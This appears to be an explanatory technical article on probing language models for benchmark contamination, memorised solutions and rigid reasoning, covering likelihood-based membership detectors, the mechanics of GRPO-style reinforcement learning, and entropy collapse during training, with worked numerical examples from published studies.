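# Entropy and perturbation probes for memorised or rigid reasoning in language models

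## What the probes look for, and how reasoning models are trained

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. A right answer alone gives little information about how the model reached it. Two kinds of test are meant to provide more. Entropy probes measure how uncertain the model is at each token it writes, and perturbation probes change the problem or the instructions and measure how much the output changes.

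Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with a problem from MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. The task is to count the whole numbers n above 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n must divide 24 and 24 has seven divisors above 1. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, only the first 40% of the problem, which ends before the number 2^24 appears. The model restored the missing words exactly, worked through the problem and answered 7. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed the same fragment as a different question and got a wrong answer.

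Qwen2.5-7B was almost certainly trained on this problem. Results across whole benchmarks support this. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, both scored zero.

When the model has the whole text of the problem, it could still work out the answer afresh, since counting the divisors of 24 is easy. Two small changes to the question would help to show whether it does. Replacing 2^24 with 2^36 changes the answer from 7 to 8, so a model that repeats a stored answer would still give 7. Keeping 2^24 but requiring n to be odd leaves only n = 3, so the answer is 1. A model with a fixed habit of counting every divisor would pass the first test but fail the second.

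### Exposure, memorisation and rigidity

Researchers make three different claims about cases like this and often fail to distinguish them. The first is that the problem was in the training data. They call this contamination, and they call problems in the data members and all others non-members. The second is that the model has memorised the solution, so it reproduces working from training, which fails if the problem is changed so that the working no longer applies. The third is that the model's reasoning is rigid, meaning that it uses a familiar method even when the problem or an instruction calls for a different one. Each claim can be true without the other two.

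A model can train on a test question and later lose any advantage it gained from it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch and inserted test questions into the training text, up to 144 times each. They measured the length of training in multiples of "Chinchilla", a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of text per model parameter. In one experiment, all the repeats came between the first and second multiple. The model at first did better on those questions than on comparable ones it had never seen, but the advantage was gone after five further multiples of clean text. The advantage does not always disappear. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, spread the repeats over the whole training run of a larger model, and found that 4 repeats left an advantage of about 1 percentage point and 144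 repeats left an advantage of 19 points.

A model can answer a problem it has never seen from memory if it has trained on a similar one. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, test models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems come out, so that no model can have trained on them. Even so, they found problems online that resembled eight from a 2025 contest, and a model could recall the solutions to those. A model can also apply a familiar method where it does not fit. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), researchers altered 279 hard competition problems, in one version so that the usual technique no longer worked. Every model did worse on that version, and many of the errors came from using the old technique without checking whether it still applied.

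A model can memorise its training examples and learn to reason at the same time. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on logic puzzles. The models came to solve nearly all the easier training puzzles but often failed on slight variants of them. Over the same period, their accuracy on new puzzles rose.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest examples of rigidity. Jang and colleagues altered the puzzle in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. They made the rabbits permanently infertile, so the population should stay constant. A reasoning model treated the condition as "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci numbers anyway. Jang and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination, where a model makes up facts, and from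 sensitivity to wording, because here the model takes in the condition and then overrides it.

The rabbit puzzle was new, so it was not contamination in the strict sense, but the Fibonacci solution is surely in every model's training text, which makes it hard to separate memorisation from rigidity. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case of rigidity in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*. After reinforcement learning, a model can settle on one narrow reasoning path even for problems absent from that training. They call this policy collapse, where the policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The path may be correct, and the model need not have copied it.

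These distinctions limit what any single test can prove. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed, word for word, 74.4% of one set of sequences it had never seen in that exact form. Perfect recall of a text is therefore weaker evidence of exposure than it seems, and the argument about Qwen depends heavily on the zero result on LiveMathBench.

### Next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning

Training starts with next-token prediction on a very large body of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss

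$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.1 adds 2.30 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probability of the exact text in the training set.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on pairs of prompts and answers, but computes it only on the answer tokens. The model learns to reproduce each answer word for word. Both stages train on fixed target strings and raise the probability that the model assigns to them.

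### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own generated answers rather than on a target string. An automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted ones more probable. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists the usual checks: comparing the final answer with a known solution, running generated code against tests, and confirming that the output follows a required format. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

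Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

1. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433.
3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
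4. Every token in an answer takes on that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of each token in the six wrong ones.

The advantages add up to zero over the group (2 × 1.73 against 6 × 0.58). Step 4 matters most for the probes. The checker tests only the result, so the update reinforces everything in a correct answer, including a detour or a lucky guess. It does not reinforce a different valid method that did not appear among the eight answers.

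If all eight answers are right, the mean is 1 and every reward minus the mean is 0. If all eight are wrong, the mean is 0 and the differences are again 0. The standard deviation is zero too, which would mean dividing zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator and the advantage comes out as exactly 0. Mroueh gives the general formula for a success rate p: a correct answer has advantage √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1−p)). For a group of eight:

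| Correct answers | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | √(p(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none are right | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none are wrong | 0 |

The last column comes from a derivation in *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which shows that the overall training update from one problem scales with √(p(1−p)), where p is the model's success rate on that problem. The update is largest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. A problem can therefore be in the reinforcement learning data and hardly change the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, acknowledge that this limits their method, because an auditor can find little when the model already solved a problem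 before RLVR.

GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. It computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio passes a bound, commonly 1.2 for increases or 0.8 for decreases, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

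Two methods related to GRPO come up often. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is older, uses the same kind of bound but measures each answer against the prediction of a second trained model, usually about as large as the first, instead of the group average. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the group average but raises the upper bound and drops the KL penalty. It also gives every token equal weight, penalises overlong answers, and discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

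DAPO raised the upper bound because a limit of 1.2 restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which is relevant to rigidity. A token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its limit, 1.08, is above the maximum probability of 1. Likely continuations can therefore become near-certain quickly, while unlikely ones gain probability slowly. DAPO reports that in early runs with plain GRPO, entropy fell fast and the answers in some groups became nearly identical.

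### Entropy and perplexity

Token-level entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. At position t it is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is the probability the model gives it at that point. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.03 + 3 × 0.046 ≈ 0.17, using natural logarithms. If all four stand at 0.25, it is log 4 ≈ 1.39, the most that four tokens allow. Computing $H_t$ at each position of an answer gives a sequence of numbers, usually low through routine algebra and higher where the working could branch.

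Perplexity measures how well the model predicted a particular text. For a text of T tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

If the model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the perplexity is 1.92, roughly what it would be if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A text that the model predicts with certainty has a perplexity of 1.

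Perplexity depends on the tokens that appear, whereas entropy depends on the whole distribution at each position. If one of the 1% tokens appears in the lopsided example above, the entropy at that position is still 0.17, but the token's perplexity is 100. Detectors for pre-training and SFT data mostly use perplexity or something close to it, because both stages raise the probability of a fixed text. These detectors do little better than guessing on RLVR data.

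### Scoring a detector

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Liu and colleagues point out that what counts as an example depends on the stage of training. In pre-training it is a passage of text, and in SFT it is a question with its answer. In RLVR it is the question alone, because the model writes the answers itself.

A detector scores each example, and a higher score means "more likely a member". Suppose four members score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four non-members score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. There are 16 ways to pair a member with a non-member, and the member has the higher score in 12 of them. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is that share, 12/16 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

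AUC averages over every possible cut-off, but someone accusing a developer of training on test problems has to pick one and cares most about avoiding false accusations. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is better suited to this purpose. In the example, a cut-off just above 0.7 catches two of the four members and flags no non-members, giving a true positive rate of 50% at a false positive rate of 0%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 catches three members but wrongly flags one non-member in four, giving a true positive rate of 75% at a false positive rate of 25%.

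Strict versions of this measure are meaningless on small test sets. Liu and colleagues use a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a test needs at least 1,000 non-members for even one false alarm to stay within that rate. Each of Tao and colleagues' tests on contest problems has 15 members and 15 non-members, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 6.7%. They report AUC.

### The problem sets

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students, with two papers of 15 problems each year and whole-number answers.
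- MATH-500 holds 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition problems with worked solutions.
- GSM8K contains school-level word problems in arithmetic, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.
- Knights and Knaves puzzles describe people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver must work out from their statements who is which.
- SAT puzzles (short for satisfiability, and nothing to do with the American school test) give a logical formula, and the solver must find true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true.

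The mathematics sets are public, and their older problems have been online for years. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. Tao and colleagues chose AIME 2025 as a contrast because it came out after their models' pre-training. Programs can generate unlimited new Knights and Knaves and SAT puzzles, so researchers can put half of them into the reinforcement learning data and know which half the model saw.

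## Why likelihood scores miss what reinforcement learning leaves behind

Pre-training and SFT both raise the probability of particular texts. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers built membership detectors to measure this increase. Each detector computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to a candidate text's tokens. The detectors differ mainly in how they adjust for text that is easy for any model to predict. They are still the usual baselines, and researchers now also apply them to RLVR models, although RLVR raises the probability of particular texts much less.

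### Five ways to score a text

The oldest score is perplexity. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) used it to guess which of a model's own outputs were copies of training data, because a model tends to give higher probability to text it has trained on. Perplexity increases with the average loss per token, so both rank texts in the same order and give the same AUC. The rule is to call a text x a member if its loss L(x) falls below a chosen threshold.

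The trouble is that a short or repetitive sentence has a low loss even if the model has never seen it. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, correct for this by comparing each text with slightly altered copies of itself:

$$s(x) = L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i)$$

BERT, a model that predicts a word from the words around it, makes the copies $\tilde{x}_i$ by swapping one word for another that fits. Mattern and colleagues use 100 copies. Suppose a text has a loss of 2.0. If its copies average 2.1, the score is 2.0 − 2.1 = −0.1, and the text is just easy to predict. If they average 2.8, the score is −0.8. The model's loss is much lower on this exact wording than on similar ones, which suggests that it trained on the text.

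The neighbour method was tested on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, after it was fine-tuned on news summaries. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method identified 8.29% of the training examples, and the plain loss identified 3.50%. Mathematics is probably harder than news, because a swapped word can make a step false and raise its loss for a reason unrelated to training.

Min-K% ignores most of the text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the hypothesis that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model considers very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer. They take the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and average their log-probabilities:

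$$\text{Min-}K\%(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_t \,\in\, \text{lowest } K\%} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here E is the number of tokens selected. K was set to 20 after five values were tried on held-out data. In a text of ten tokens, this setting selects two. If those two have probabilities 0.02 and 0.05, the score is −3.45. If they have probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.41, and the text is more likely to be a member of the training data.

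A low probability can mean different things, however. Sometimes the model expected another token, and sometimes many tokens were possible and none could have a high probability. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, a method that first circulated in 2024, separate the two cases by comparing each token with the alternatives at its position:

$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

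In this formula, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own distribution at position $t$. The mean $\mu_t$ equals $-H_t$, where $H_t$ is the token-level entropy. The final score averages the lowest K% of the $z_t$ values.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of ten tokens gives the actual next token a probability of 0.2. If the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual token is the most likely one, and $z_t$ = +2.0. If one other token has probability 0.72 and the remaining eight have 0.01 each, $z_t$ = −0.57. Min-K% would treat the two cases the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on fixed text tends to make each training token a local peak of the distribution, so a high $z_t$ suggests that the text was in the training data. This argument depends on the model having been trained to predict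 that exact text.

Recall measures the effect of putting other text in front of the candidate. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, build a prefix P from texts that the model is known not to have seen, and compute

$$\text{Recall}(x) = \frac{LL(x \mid P)}{LL(x)},$$

where LL is the average log-probability per token, a negative number. An unfamiliar prefix disturbs the model's predictions more when it had already learned the text. If a member goes from −2.0 to −2.6, its score is 1.3. A non-member that goes from −3.0 to −3.15 scores 1.05.

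Recall looks much better than the other four methods on WikiMIA, a test set that Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia pages about events. On 32-token texts, averaged over six models, the AUC was 0.66 for loss, 0.67 for the neighbour method, 0.68 for Min-K%, 0.75 for Min-K%++ and 0.90 for Recall. But the members in WikiMIA are pages from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 onwards, so a method can score well by detecting differences in period or subject. On MIMIR, which takes members and non-members from the same sources and selects them to be alike, all five methods averaged between 0.52 and 0.59.

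Recall had a further advantage on WikiMIA. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) criticises Recall for taking its prefixes from known non-members in the test set, which gave it information the other methods did not have.

Even on pre-training data, the detectors are weak. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) tested Min-K% and Min-K%++ on five models of 2.7 to 20 billion parameters and got average AUCs between 0.56 and 0.62, depending on text length. Paraphrasing the texts lowered the AUCs further. One reason for the weak results is that pre-training typically uses each text only once. SFT usually repeats a small set of examples several times, and the same scores can detect those examples very well.

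### Fixed texts and rewarded answers

A gradient gives the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues set the gradients of the two methods side by side. For SFT, with a question q and a fixed answer o from the dataset D, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim D}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's policy. For RLVR with GRPO, leaving out the limit on how far one update can go, it is

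$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{RLVR}} = \mathbb{E}_{q,\;o_i\sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\;\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t}),$$

$$m_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})} - 1\right).$$

The SFT and RLVR gradients both contain the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which raises the probability of a token. In SFT the tokens come from the dataset, and the update always pushes their probability up. In RLVR the tokens come from G answers the model has just written, and the weight $m_{i,t}$ can be positive or negative. The main part of this weight is the advantage $\hat{A}_i$, which is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. The part with β comes from the KL penalty. If a token has become more likely than it is in the frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,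 the fraction is below 1 and the penalty pushes the token's probability back down.

RLVR computes its gradient from the model's own outputs, not from the published solution to the problem. It can reinforce the published wording if the model happens to reproduce it exactly, but this is unlikely for a long solution, which has many possible wordings.

RLVR can even make the published solution less likely. Suppose the solution opens with "Since", and the model starts its own answers with "We" 50% of the time, "Let" 30% of the time and "Since" 20% of the time. SFT on this solution raises the probability of "Since". If RLVR finds that answers starting with "We" are more often right, it might raise "We" to 80% and lower "Since" to 10%. Halving a probability adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss at that token, so the loss on the published solution goes up even though the model may have become better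 at the problem.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) describes the same difference in terms of information. If the reward is only right or wrong, k sampled answers carry at most k bits about how to do the task. Eight answers with two right carry about 6.5 bits, while eight right answers carry none, which fits the zero advantage that GRPO gives them. A worked solution of 200 tokens that the model predicts with a perplexity of 2 contains 200 bits, and SFT trains the model to absorb all of them, including wording choices unrelated to the mathematics.

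Morris and colleagues tested this by letting training adjust only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K with GRPO, and to 83% with SFT. Since 208 bits are about enough to store one GSM8K solution, the improvement did not come from storing solutions to thousands of training problems. Some of it may have come from better use of what the model had already learned, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have met similar problems in pre-training. RLVR could therefore lead a model to repeat a solution it had memorised before RLVR began.

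### The same problems under SFT and RLVR

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They chose Qwen2-7B, an older model, because newer ones are more likely to have been trained on the benchmarks. They took 64 problems from MATH-500 as members and another 64 as non-members. Both sets contained only problems that the model solved in some of 32 attempts and failed in others, so that GRPO would have both right and wrong answers to learn from.

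Dai and colleagues mixed the 64 members with 576 other problems to make a pool of 640. For each problem, the model wrote 32 answers, and a checker compared each final answer with the correct one. A right answer earned 1 point, with a bonus of 0.05 for putting the final answer in the required box. The reward did not use the published solution. Each update covered 64 problems, so ten updates made one pass through the pool, including each member once. This let them match one and two passes of RLVR with one and two passes of SFT.

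They scored the published solutions with two of the standard detectors:

| Model | AUC from loss | AUC from Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| SFT, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR, one pass | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| RLVR, two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

Loss was useless as a detector before SFT and very good after two passes of it. The same number of RLVR passes changed its AUC by only 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to +0.016).

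Several results count against the explanation that RLVR left no trace because it did too little. Average accuracy on the pool rose from 54.9% during the first pass to 71.8% during the second, and 59 of the 64 members produced at least one update with a non-zero advantage. RLVR also had a large effect on the quantity that the detectors measure, in the opposite direction from SFT. The loss per token on members' published solutions rose by 0.24 nats after one pass and 0.56 after two (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The second figure corresponds to multiplying perplexity by about 1.75.

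The loss on non-members rose by the same amount, to within 0.01 nats. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.56 to all of them leaves it unchanged. An auditor who had the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the old loss from the new would see a rise of about 0.56 in both groups and learn nothing about which problems were in the training data. After SFT, by contrast, members' loss ended up 0.16 nats lower relative to non-members'.

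Dai and colleagues also checked whether the difference was present inside the model but absent from its output. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden state. They trained a linear probe to predict the next token of the published solution from this hidden state, and called the probe's improvement in loss over a baseline the decodable information. They also fed the hidden state directly to the model's output layer, and called its improvement over the same baseline the used information. The baseline uses only token frequencies.

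In the deep layers, SFT raised decodable information by 0.042 nats more for members than for non-members, and used information by 0.182 nats more. Under RLVR, those differences were 0.002 and 0.028 nats. RLVR lowered used information at the final layer by 0.53 nats overall, so it changed how the model predicted these solutions, but the change was almost equal for both groups.

The model's accuracy did separate members from non-members. Dai and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of the 128 problems before and after RLVR. Accuracy rose from 0.141 to 0.170 on members and fell from 0.132 to 0.088 on non-members. The gap grew from 0.009 to 0.082 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.159).

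That interval barely excludes zero, and the decline on non-members contributed more to the gap than the improvement on members. The members also gained far less than the pool as a whole, so a longer run might produce a clearer difference in accuracy, and perhaps in likelihood too. The gap is evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show whether the model reasons better about those 64 problems or remembers some of their final answers, because either would increase the reward.

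Likelihood scores can still reveal membership after reinforcement learning when the reward depends on the text itself. Dai and colleagues also studied an auditing method that brings out traces of earlier training by using reinforcement learning to reward a model for reconstructing a candidate text. On AIME problems that a different model had already seen in SFT, used information ended up 0.185 nats higher for members than for non-members, about the same difference as SFT produced in the RLVR comparison. They conclude that likelihood tests work best when training acts directly on the quantity the tests measure, as it does in SFT or with a reward for reproducing a text, but not with a reward for the right final answer.

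### Interpreting a score near 0.5

An auditor who runs a likelihood test on a reasoning model and finds nothing cannot conclude that the model never trained on the benchmark. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how much such a test could have found. They define a detector's efficacy e as the difference between the average scores of members and non-members, divided by the standard deviation of the non-members' scores. If the auditor tests m problems, the smallest exposed share of the benchmark that the test will detect 80% of the time, at a false positive rate of 5%, is roughly

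$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

A detector with an AUC of 0.55 has an efficacy of about 0.18 if the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal variance. On all 500 problems of MATH-500, α is then about 0.63, so more than a third of the time the test would miss a developer who had trained on half the benchmark. The formula is a rough guide, because in Shihab and colleagues' own experiments it was unreliable when the sample size it gave was small.

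Under the formula, a weak signal can also add up over a large benchmark, which matters because perplexity slightly beats chance on some RL-trained models. If the efficacy is zero, however, no number of problems is enough, and the loss scores after RLVR in Dai and colleagues' experiment had an efficacy close to zero.

Reinforcement learning can also make earlier contamination harder to find. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that evidence of contamination introduced during SFT weakens after GRPO training.

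*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports a result that seems to contradict this. It examined Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO from a Qwen2.5 base on a public set of problems. The researchers prompted the model 100,000 times with only the standard opening of a conversation. It usually wrote a question, some working and an answer, and some of the questions matched training problems word for word. Many training questions were also more likely under the trained model than under the base model. For some, the likelihood rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of a million.

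These figures are for the questions, whereas Dai and colleagues measured the published solutions. The RLVR gradient is conditioned on the question but has no term that directly raises the probability of the question's tokens. Any increase must be a side effect of training on the answers, and the paper does not identify the mechanism. It also does not compare these questions with similar ones outside the training set, so RLVR may have made questions of that style more likely in general, much as it raised the loss on published solutions for both members and non-members.

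## What reinforcement learning does to entropy, and what entropy cannot show

RLVR barely changes the likelihood a model assigns to published solutions, but it greatly changes the answers the model generates. Researchers usually measure this change with token-level entropy, averaged over those answers. Entropy tends to drop steeply early in training, which is called entropy collapse, and the model's attempts at a problem then become more alike. Low entropy alone is an unreliable sign of memorised or rigid reasoning, because entropy also falls for harmless reasons and can stay high in a model that hardly responds to the question.

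### Why rewarding sampled answers lowers entropy

Suppose that at one point in its working a model writes "So" with probability 0.8 and "But" with probability 0.2. The entropy there is 0.50. The model gets these probabilities from a number for each token, called a logit: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by their sum. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, derive how one sampled answer moves the logits. With a step size of 1, chosen to make the changes easy to see, the update works like this:

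1. The model writes "So" and reaches the right answer, and every token in the answer gets an advantage of +1.
2. The logit of the chosen token rises by the advantage times one minus its probability. For "So" that is 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2.
3. The logit of every other token falls by the advantage times that token's own probability. For "But" that is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.
4. "So" now has probability 0.86 and "But" has 0.14. The entropy has dropped to 0.41.

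"But" became less likely even though the model did not sample it. If "So" had led to a wrong answer and received an advantage of −1, its probability would have fallen to 0.73 and the entropy would have risen to 0.58.

This does not yet explain why entropy falls overall. When the model writes "But" and reaches the right answer, the logit of "But" rises by 0.8, four times as much as the logit of "So" rose. The model writes "But" only a quarter as often, so if the two tokens have the same advantage, the effects cancel on average. Entropy falls on average when the more likely token also gets the higher reward.

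Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. For a small update with step size η, the change in entropy at one position is

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)\,A(a)\big),$$

where π(a) is the probability of token a and A(a) is its average advantage. Suppose "So" has an average advantage of +0.25 and "But" has −1. The covariance is 0.089, so the formula predicts a drop of 0.089 in entropy at a step size of 1, and the exact drop is also 0.089. With the signs swapped, so that the rare token is the better one, the formula predicts a rise of 0.089 and the exact rise is 0.084.

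The covariance is usually positive because a trained model's likely answers are right more often than its unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues tracked it during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as a single choice. The covariance was large at first, when entropy fell fastest, and stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easier problems.

Later tests of the formula disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports entropy changes that contradict the prediction and attributes them to clipping, the limit GRPO puts on how far a token's probability can move. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared the covariance with the measured change in entropy over 44 intervals between checkpoints from 11 training runs. The covariance predicted the direction correctly in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

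Clipping makes entropy collapse worse because it restricts unlikely tokens the most. In the example, it would remove most of the large push to "But" that balanced the frequent small pushes to "So". *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that under GRPO, updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh updates that raise it, and that a higher upper clipping limit preserves more of the entropy-raising updates.

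Jin and colleagues measured the size of these effects by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B in many ways. Before training, the model's entropy was about 0.37 and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 20.4%.

| Training method | Entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the usual limits | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| GRPO without limits | 0.067 | 45.0 |
| GRPO with the upper limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 |
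| Only tokens with zero or positive advantage | 0.015 | 42.3 |
| Only tokens with zero or negative advantage | 0.884 | 42.7 |
| GRPO with a bonus that keeps entropy near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4 |

Jin and colleagues conclude from the fourth and fifth rows that tokens with positive advantages drive the collapse. The highest entropy in the table is about 60 times the lowest, yet those two runs have almost the same accuracy, which matters for anyone who wants to use entropy as a probe.

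### Does a model trade entropy for reward?

Cui and colleagues had reported a much tighter link. They trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. They fitted the relation between validation accuracy R and entropy H with

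$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Take a = 0.25 and b = 0.75 as an illustration. At an entropy of 0.6 the accuracy is 29%, at 0.3 it is 41%, and at zero it reaches its ceiling, b − a = 50%. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of Qwen2.5 runs, they predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

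This suggests that a model gains accuracy by losing variety, and stops improving once no variety is left. Cui and colleagues cautioned that the relation might not be universal, since researchers using other models or training data had seen different patterns. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an equation of the same form, but only under restrictive conditions, including a particular learning-rate schedule.

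The last row of the table is good evidence against a fixed exchange rate between entropy and accuracy, because accuracy rose as far as in any other row while entropy stayed near its starting value. Jin and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy varied by benchmark, from −0.89 on a programming test to +0.63 on a test of following instructions. Cui and colleagues' own remedies, which limit updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, are further evidence. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary of their work in a training library's documentation, the better method raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score over seven benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2 and kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did. The fitted curve therefore describes plain training runs well, but an auditor cannot use it to infer a model's ability or rigidity from its entropy.

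### The few tokens where reasoning branches

Averaging entropy over a whole answer also hides where the uncertainty lies. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy at each of over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. Very low-entropy tokens mostly completed words, code or mathematical expressions. High-entropy tokens, which the researchers call forking tokens, were often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions.

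They tested this by changing the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random as it rises. Lowering it only at the forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it everywhere else. Raising it at the forking tokens gave much better results than raising it at the other tokens, where a higher temperature could produce nonsense.

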